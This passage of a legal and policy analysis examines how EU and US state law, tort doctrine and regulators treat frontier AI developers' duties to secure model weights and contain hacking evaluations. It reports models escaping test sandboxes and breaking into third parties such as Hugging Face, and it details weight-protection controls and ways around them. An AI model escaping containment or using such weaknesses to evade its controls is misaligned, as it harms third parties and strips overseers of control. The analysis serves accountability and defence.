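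The word "systemic" makes it legally difficult to apply the Act's duties to a sandbox failure. If a model escapes from a test in California and defaces one website in Ohio, that would not count as a significant impact on the EU market. A developer could argue that such a failure is an ordinary accident, for which the victim can sue under ordinary law.

The duty covers possible risks as well as harm that has already happened, which weakens that defence. A model that can break into one company can probably break into others, and it can run as many copies of itself as the computing budget allows. The chapter also treats loss of control as a systemic risk without further proof, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An escaped model that staff can no longer direct would fit this definition, but one they can stop within minutes might not. The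 defence probably succeeds for a mediocre model and probably fails for the best hacking models, so the duty becomes stricter as models improve.

**Developers must mitigate risks from development.** Point (b) uses the word "development", which in its ordinary sense includes a test to decide whether a model is ready for release. Signatories can't excuse a test because it is internal or because the model lacks safeguards. The chapter's definition of "use" includes the company's own use, and its definition of "model" generally covers versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory may proceed with development or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, so it must justify running the test as well as releasing the product.

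A signatory must finish its safety framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If a developer knows early that a large model will cross the computing threshold, the framework may be due during training. But the full risk assessment is compulsory only before the model goes on the market. Lighter checks are enough at earlier points, unless they reveal a reason for more.

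The developer therefore needs to know how dangerous the model is to decide how securely to run the hacking test, but it runs the test to find that out. The cautious solution is to build the sandbox on the assumption that the model has the ability being tested. The chapter partly supports this. Signatories must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that earlier tests underestimated the model, and should take the trend in capabilities into account, but no provision requires or recommends building for the worst plausible result.

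The Act's duty to mitigate risk doesn't quite require developers to contain their tests, because they could reduce the risk in other ways. They could test a weaker version of the model, remove some of its tools, have people watch every run, or let it attack only simulated targets.

In a serious hacking test, most of these alternatives either spoil the measurement or provide too little protection. Using a weaker model or poorer tools would defeat the purpose of the test, and the chapter requires tests whose results hold outside the laboratory. People cannot read thousands of commands as the agents issue them. Simulated targets are useful, but the model may still find a way to real ones. That leaves a barrier around the model, combined with monitoring that can stop a run.

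The text does not specify how tight the barrier must be. A sealed sandbox is safest but makes the test less realistic. A few approved, closely monitored connections could be adequate. Unmonitored access to the whole internet is very hard to reconcile with point (b) when the model does not refuse requests and has been told to break into systems.

### Can the cybersecurity duty do the same work?

Point (d) requires protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, which do not include a third party's website. That wording makes it hard for a regulator to rely on point (d), though it might prefer to because it would not have to show how large the danger to the EU market was.

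Recital 115 offers little help. It lists leaks, thefts, unauthorised releases and cyberattacks, all of which happen to a model or its developer. It also lists the circumvention of safety measures, which in isolation could describe a model getting round its own sandbox. But the recital presents the list as a matter of "malicious use or attacks", which suggests a person defeating the safeguards, for instance with a cleverly worded prompt. The European Commission's chapter includes the model among the possible attackers but does not add to the targets that need protection. Its security commitment concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

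It is also uncertain whether a test cluster is part of the model's "physical infrastructure". The servers that store and run the weights must be, but it is less clear whether the term covers machines that only execute the model's commands, or the services that supply those machines with software. One can argue that all of these form a single system during a test, and that a flaw anywhere in it gives an attacker a path to the weights. The chapter's requirement of intrusion detection on all networks and devices suggests that a developer should include the sandbox machines in its security programme.

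If a regulator establishes that the test cluster counts as infrastructure, the developer must keep intruders out of it and, since the code counts models as potential insiders, stop the model from taking it over. The developer could meet both requirements even if the model attacked a third party over a permitted connection without damaging the cluster. Point (d) therefore gives good grounds for blocking connections from the sandbox to the developer's own network, where the weights are, but the grounds for blocking connections to anyone else are in point (b).

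### The hacking test under EU law

The hypothetical developer introduced at the start, with its refusal-free model and outside testing firm, plans to sell the model in the EU and has signed the code.

| Decision | What the developer should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the version without refusals | Protect it at least as well as the finished product | Article 55(1)(d) |
| How to protect it | Register and encrypt every copy; restrict access to approved people and programs | Code |
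| Connection between sandbox and weights | Leave the model no way to reach the stored weights | Code |
| Software packages | Supply them without giving agents general internet access | Argument from Article 55(1)(b) |
| Agents running for days | Watch the outgoing traffic and be able to stop a run at once | Mostly argument from Article 55(1)(b); the code requires intrusion detection |
| Choice of testing firm | Check that the firm has suitable information security | Code |
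| The firm's own sandbox | Agree on its limits before connecting the model | Argument from Article 55(1)(b) |

The code sets no stricter rules for the version without refusals than for other unreleased weights. The case for giving fewer people access to that version rests on the code's general principle that measures should be proportionate to the risk.

The European Commission's chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which gives a model many opportunities to escape. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping in each run, and the developer ran 300 tasks ten times each, the probability of at least one escape would be about 95%. A sandbox that has held in a short trial may therefore be inadequate for the full test.

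The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the testing firm connect. The rules on interfaces, including user approval and a limit on output, then apply to the connection. An outside evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", a requirement that again serves mainly to prevent leaks of secrets. Article 55 puts the duty to mitigate on the developer, with no exception for work it hands to others. If the model escapes the firm's sandbox, the developer can argue that it did not build or run that sandbox, but the model was running on the developer's servers throughout. The developer could have refused to connect it until it had seen how the sandbox worked, and could have cut the connection at any time.

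A company that has not signed the code has the same duties but fewer instructions for meeting them. The rows of the table that rest on the code alone do not apply to it, and it would have to persuade the Commission that the measures it took instead were adequate. If the developer never sells the model in the EU, even the rows that rest on Article 55 may not apply.

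## 2025 to 2026: American state laws and the older duty of reasonable care

A developer that never sells a model in Europe still has duties under American state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, relies on disclosure instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *SB 53*, called the approach "very light-touch" and listed lawmakers' concessions to the bill's opponents, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

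### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded new laboratory with no customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without writing a safety framework. It would still have to report the most serious incidents, publish some basic facts about each model it released, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

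A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. Another of the ten is how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Transfer includes theft and leaks, and modification includes sabotage, such as an employee secretly retraining a model to obey him. A framework that dealt only with outside hackers would therefore be incomplete. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that copies its own weights, since a "party" in legal English is normally a person or an organisation. It is also unclear whether weights are still "unreleased" once customers can use the model through the developer's servers, though they probably are, because nobody outside the developer has received the file.

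Another clause of SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law doesn't define internal use, but testing by the developer's own staff fits the ordinary meaning. A model's escape from its sandbox fits this clause better than the clause on weights.

The difficulty is the word "catastrophic", which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An autonomous attack launched from a hacking test qualifies only if it could cause harm on that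 scale, so a developer could leave out any plan for keeping its models away from small companies' servers.

The public learns little about models that a developer only uses internally. Developers publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and giving an outside firm access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

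### How a published promise becomes binding

SB 53 does not require a particular level of security. The committee noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

A technical guideline can become a legal duty when a developer publishes a commitment to follow it. A sample clause in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) commits the developer to meeting RAND's SL3 goal before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. If a large developer published that clause and then trained such a model on a network that a ten-person criminal team could probably steal from, it would violate SB 53. The developer could avoid this violation by promising only to take industry guidance into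 account.

Developers therefore have an incentive to promise little. Anthropic follows its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights, to comply with SB 53. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further than the law requires. Keeping the two separate is reasonable, since a company that sets ambitious goals will sometimes miss them, but it leaves the more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

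Vague wording also makes a violation hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but acknowledged having no definitive test for that ability.

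Supporters of disclosure reply that it at least makes weak promises visible. Customers, insurers, journalists and rival laboratories can compare frameworks, and a company that names no class of attacker will stand out if its competitors name one. Anthropic also argues that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. A developer may still weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

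Developers are hardest to compare on security, because each may redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. A detailed account of how it guards its weights is an obvious candidate for redaction. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could probably obtain that text in a lawsuit, but customers and rivals cannot see it. The fine is also a weak deterrent, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost the company more.

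### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
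- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a leading model, the theft would become reportable under the first category only if somebody got hurt, and by then it might be impossible to show that the attacker used the stolen copy. An escaped model that steals data or shuts down a server falls outside the third category if nobody is injured. The committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

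Only the fourth definition requires no harm, but it does require deception, so a model that simply gets through a badly configured barrier may not meet it. People disputed whether the testing incidents of 2026 met any of these definitions.

The act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage or loss. They protect employees who manage such risks from retaliation if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The state may therefore hear about badly guarded weights from an employee long before the company must report anything.

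### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. New York's governor signed a replacement for the state's original 2025 law on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's clauses on weights and internal use, and its four kinds of incident, almost word for word. The main differences are in timing, supervision and penalties.

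| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | As in California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief |
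| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

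New York's words "in detail" could matter for model weights, because a framework that only promises strong security would be hard to defend there, at least in its unredacted form. The new office can write rules to implement the act, including extra reporting requirements, but the act does not clearly authorise it to set a security level.

The Illinois audit addresses the redaction problem. From 2028, an independent auditor with access to the unredacted documents must assess whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could discover, for example, that a company keeps its weights in thirty places after promising to keep them in three, but this would not be a breach of the framework if the company had made no promise about the number of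 copies.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53 does not directly require either. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them.

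Each of the three acts preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that has followed its framework can still be sued for negligence. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

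### Negligence

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Courts have developed these rules case by case, so negligence law has no list of precautions for a company with a dangerous model.

Reasonable care is the care that a sensible person would take in the defendant's position. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

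B < P × L

Suppose limiting outgoing data would cost a developer $3 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a theft that causes $1 billion in harm from 2% to 1%. The limit would prevent an expected loss of $10 million a year, so it would be careless to do without it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. RAND's feasibility scores, among the few published estimates, cover only single steps of an attack. The formula is still useful for ranking precautions. For example, the case for deleting forgotten copies of a developer's weights is much easier to make than the case for rebuilding its whole network to SL4.

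The defendant must also have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not necessarily the exact sequence of events. Developers themselves produce much of the evidence that a harm was foreseeable. If a company's own evaluations show that its model is excellent at hacking, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a break-in by that model. This could tempt companies to test less, but skipping tests that competitors run would itself look careless.

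A developer could cite common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't a complete defence. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Similarly, none of RAND's most urgent measures was in wide use among developers in 2024, but that would not excuse a developer for omitting a cheap one. A developer could still defend itself for lacking something nobody could buy, such as the SL5 hardware that RAND proposed.

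Negligence law supports a duty to secure model weights only indirectly, because a company is generally free to be careless with its own property. A claim arises when someone uses stolen weights to hurt a third person, and courts hesitate to hold an owner liable for what a thief does later. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the key in the ignition was not liable to a person injured by the thief's driving. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the court upheld a verdict for people injured by the thief of a two-ton truck, which had been left overnight with its key in a rough neighbourhood. Theft was more likely there, and a heavy truck is more dangerous than a car when a thief drives it. A frontier model's weights are more like the truck, but the victim would still have to prove that the criminal used the stolen model and that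 it made a difference.

**Containing tests.** The causal chain is much shorter here, since the developer chose the model, switched off its refusals, gave it the task and built the sandbox. The main obstacle is that courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. The California Supreme Court did so in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when local businesses sued over income they lost after a huge leak drove residents away. A company that spent a month rebuilding hacked servers might be refused for the same reason, whereas a patient injured because a hospital's computers failed would not. The developer could also blame the victim's own poor security, and New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves the argument that somebody else was responsible. Negligence law gives better grounds for requiring developers to contain tests than to secure weights, while the EU's cybersecurity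 duty gives better grounds for requiring them to secure weights.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

People who carry out certain dangerous activities are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, and the usual modern example is blasting. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many courts follow, the rule applies when an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone involved takes reasonable care, and the activity is not in common usage.

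Hacking tests on models without refusals are certainly uncommon, so lawyers would argue about the other condition. A claimant could cite OpenAI's conclusion, after the July break-in, that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust. The developer could reply that a disconnected sandbox removes most of the danger to outsiders, so an escape usually means someone was careless and the victim should sue for negligence. Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). He refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Most computer intrusions also cause no physical harm.

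Stored weights fit the rule even less well, because they cause no harm until someone runs them. The closest precedent is probably *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable despite the crime. But stored explosives can destroy the surrounding neighbourhood, whereas the harm from a stolen model happens elsewhere, after a criminal has chosen a target.

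If a court did apply strict liability, it would not have to decide which controls were adequate. The developer would pay for the harm from any escape and could choose how to prevent the next one. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026), but it concerns ChatGPT, so a ruling may offer little guidance on weights or sandboxes.

### Wyndham and LabMD

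A negligence suit requires a victim who has suffered harm, but a regulator can act earlier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has derived fairly specific security requirements from the FTC Act's general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Act does not list any data-security measures. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

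In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times and stole payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card data in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points, among other lapses. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed. It held that companies were entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, and that the statute's cost-benefit test gave Wyndham enough notice, especially after the second break-in. The company settled before any court decided whether its security had been unfair.

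An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different federal appeals court assumed that careless data security could be an unfair practice, but it cancelled the order for being too vague to enforce. A court can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the company could tell what the order required, and this one required a complete overhaul of LabMD's security without specifying how much would be enough. The FTC has since written more specific orders.

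The two decisions are more compatible than they seem. A regulator may accuse a company of violating a general standard, but when it orders the company to improve, it must specify how.

A case about stolen weights would be harder for the FTC than *Wyndham*, where the stolen card numbers belonged to customers. Weights belong to the company, so the FTC would have to show that criminals were likely to injure consumers with the stolen model. A testing failure would be closer to *Wyndham* if an escaped model reached a business that holds personal data, since the people whose data it holds cannot protect themselves. The ban on deception may be easier to use in both cases, because a company that advertises strict controls it doesn't have is misleading its customers. By October 2026 the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, including rogue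 agents, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

### State attorneys general turn to general law

States have their own bans on unfair and deceptive practices. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes when its models broke into Hugging Face. The letter cited no AI safety law. The attorneys general asked the company to stop running tests that prompt models to attempt advanced exploitation until it could show that it could control them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks,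 including during testing.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). California argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society, reasoning that resembles the FTC's and Learned Hand's. It also calls OpenAI's assurances about safety deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). To show that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, the state notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that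 the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, though the number of violations could be large. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Bonta also wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. An order that said only this would invite the objection that succeeded in *LabMD*. California's courts need not follow that decision, but a judge would still have to know what the order required before punishing OpenAI for disobeying it. The state would probably have to ask for specific measures, such as blocking unmonitored internet access during hacking tests, and persuade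 the judge that they were right.

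## 2025 to spring 2026: how developers protected model weights

A court or regulator deciding which security measures are reasonable will probably look first at what frontier developers already do. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all of them cover the security of model weights except the one from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

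Most of these policies resemble Anthropic's first policy of September 2023, which Anthropic describes as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must apply stricter safeguards. The companies differ in which abilities they count as dangerous, which attackers they intend to stop, how much they disclose about their controls and who checks them.

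### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy calls for these safeguards when a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 had this ability but could not rule it out, and that it wanted to find faults in the new protections before it needed them.

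ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. Under it, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

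The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Even a skilled spy without such access counts as a "basic" insider. The standard therefore leaves out the employees who could most easily steal the weights, whereas RAND wrote its SL3 benchmark with insiders in mind.

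Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Given the timing, the company may have narrowed the standard because it could not yet meet the old one.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a different reason. For the weapons threat, Anthropic was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft of the weights. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal them.

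This is only partly convincing. If one employee puts the weights on a file-sharing site, anyone can get an unguarded model, and the company can't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument is weaker still for a model that is good at hacking, since a single criminal gang with a copy could do a lot of damage. The standard excludes these employees, but several of the company's controls still apply to them. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, requires a security goal that covers insiders, so meeting ASL-3 may not be enough to comply with the code.

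Anthropic reported that outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which it did not describe. The company also hires specialists to attack its systems. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the 5% in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so some people or systems were evidently still exempt from some controls.

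By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 required ASL-3 protection. In that month's risk report, Anthropic still excluded the same attackers and acknowledged that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made.

### How the main controls work

Anthropic said its approach involved more than 100 controls. An attacker normally gets into an employee's computer or a cloud server, obtains wider permissions, reaches the weights and sends them out. Each control makes one or two of these steps harder.

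Allow-listing protects employees' computers by letting them run only approved software. The computer checks each program's digital fingerprint or its maker's signature against a list before running it. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new malware. With allow-listing, even new malware probably won't start if an employee opens an infected attachment.

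An attacker can get around an allow-list by using the software it permits. A permitted browser may have an unknown flaw, and a permitted programming tool can run harmful instructions. Anthropic claimed only that allow-listing, combined with software that monitors for intrusions, blocks less sophisticated malware. Allow-listing is also awkward for an AI company because its researchers constantly write and run new code.

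Two-person authorisation protects model weights because a thief who takes over one account still has to fool or recruit somebody else. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page, Anthropic aimed to end permanent high-privilege access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

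This safeguard depends on the second person. Someone who gets twenty requests a day may approve them all without reading them, and two employees who conspire can approve each other's requests. The approval also does not limit what the employee does with the weights while the permission lasts.

Several smaller measures make a stolen login less useful. According to Anthropic, its security keys work only with the genuine login page, which protects against fake ones, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Its systems also reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. The October 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so they rarely trigger false alarms.

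Encryption in use, the technique behind confidential computing, keeps the weights readable only inside a sealed part of the hardware. The developer must therefore verify that the right program is running there. When the sealed part starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. A separate server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on the list, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

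If an administrator secretly adds a line of code that saves the weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the server does not release the key. The method fails if the approved program has a flaw, or if the administrator gets the harmful line approved. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Anthropic did not make confidential computing a priority, despite the enthusiasm of RAND's experts. In February 2026 it was considering a study of whether it could use the technology throughout its research and development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The two projects it had under way by April were a small prototype of an extremely secure research environment and a way to verify which set of weights had produced a given answer. Such verification helps to detect tampering but does not prevent theft.

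### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Anthropic considered most of its controls ordinary good practice, but called its limits on outgoing bandwidth more unusual and experimental. File sizes are in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so the time a thief needs to send the weights out is:

time in seconds = (size in bytes × 8) ÷ (bits per second)

Anthropic describes its own model weights as "multi-terabyte". Two terabytes, a size chosen for illustration, is 16 trillion bits. Transferring that much data takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed.

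| Speed limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy compressed to a tenth (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

The last column follows RAND's advice to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the file size, which makes the limit look much less protective. At 10 megabits per second, a thief who started copying the compressed version on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon.

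The limit therefore depends on monitoring, because a thief who goes unnoticed can keep copying until the transfer is complete. At 10 megabits per second, about 108 gigabytes leave in a day. A security team that notices the transfer and stops it within an hour loses at most 4.5 gigabytes, which is 2% of even the compressed copy.

Companies can't set the limit on outgoing data too low, because the model's answers count toward it. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at four bytes per token, would send 32 megabits of text per second, so a total limit of 10 megabits per second would cut off most customers. If the company allowed the full 32, a thief who disguised the weights as answers could extract two terabytes in less than six days. Research computers don't serve customers, so a company can limit them more strictly.

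Some thefts avoid the limit. An employee could carry the weights out on a disk. An intruder could copy them to another customer's storage at the same cloud provider, perhaps without using the restricted connection. Anthropic therefore also blocks its systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Limits set separately for each exit also add up, so ten exits limited to 10 megabits each allow 100 megabits in total.

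The limit also does little to protect smaller secrets. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could copy out 50 megabytes of training code in 40 seconds. The limit can't stop an intruder from altering the weights in place or using the model without copying it.

Anthropic called its 2025 limits "preliminary" and did not publish a figure. It expected to eventually make them so strict that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. To set up the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its network, which had already helped it detect intrusions.

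Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which complicates protecting the weights. According to its ASL-3 report, Anthropic requires "equivalent" security from third parties. The report's examples include access approval and protection against insiders, but not bandwidth limits.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

The other companies published much less about the controls they had built. The table summarises four frameworks as METR quoted them in December 2025.

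| Company | When stricter security applies | Attackers it intends to stop | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement; more at "Critical" | Not specified | Six areas, including defence in depth, access management and auditing |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks or automated AI research | Those that match the recommended RAND level | RAND levels 2 to 4, with the measures left open |
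| Microsoft | "High" or "critical" risk | At high risk, most cybercrime groups and insiders | Restricted access, encrypted weights, simulated thefts |
| Meta | "High" or "critical" risk in cybersecurity, chemistry or biology | Not specified | Access for a core research team only, or at "critical" for a few experts |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls while the company is still developing a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability requires additional safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. The framework's six areas of security practice are general enough to apply to almost any large company. Because the framework doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, OpenAI could follow all six at either RAND's SL2 or SL4.

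Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that reach its first critical level in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. The company adds that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 for such models.

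An outsider can look up what these levels mean, which is an advantage over OpenAI's list. But SL2, the level for lone professional hackers, is low for a model that helps people make weapons, and Anthropic aims higher for a similar ability. Google has also signed the EU's code, which requires it to plan for insiders and for a ten-person criminal team. For models the code covers, Google therefore needs stronger security than its own framework recommends.

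Microsoft comes closest to naming a testable standard, although it promises outside help with its simulated thefts only "where appropriate". At its strictest tier, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". At its moderate tier, security depends on the release strategy, which makes sense for a company that has published the weights of many models.

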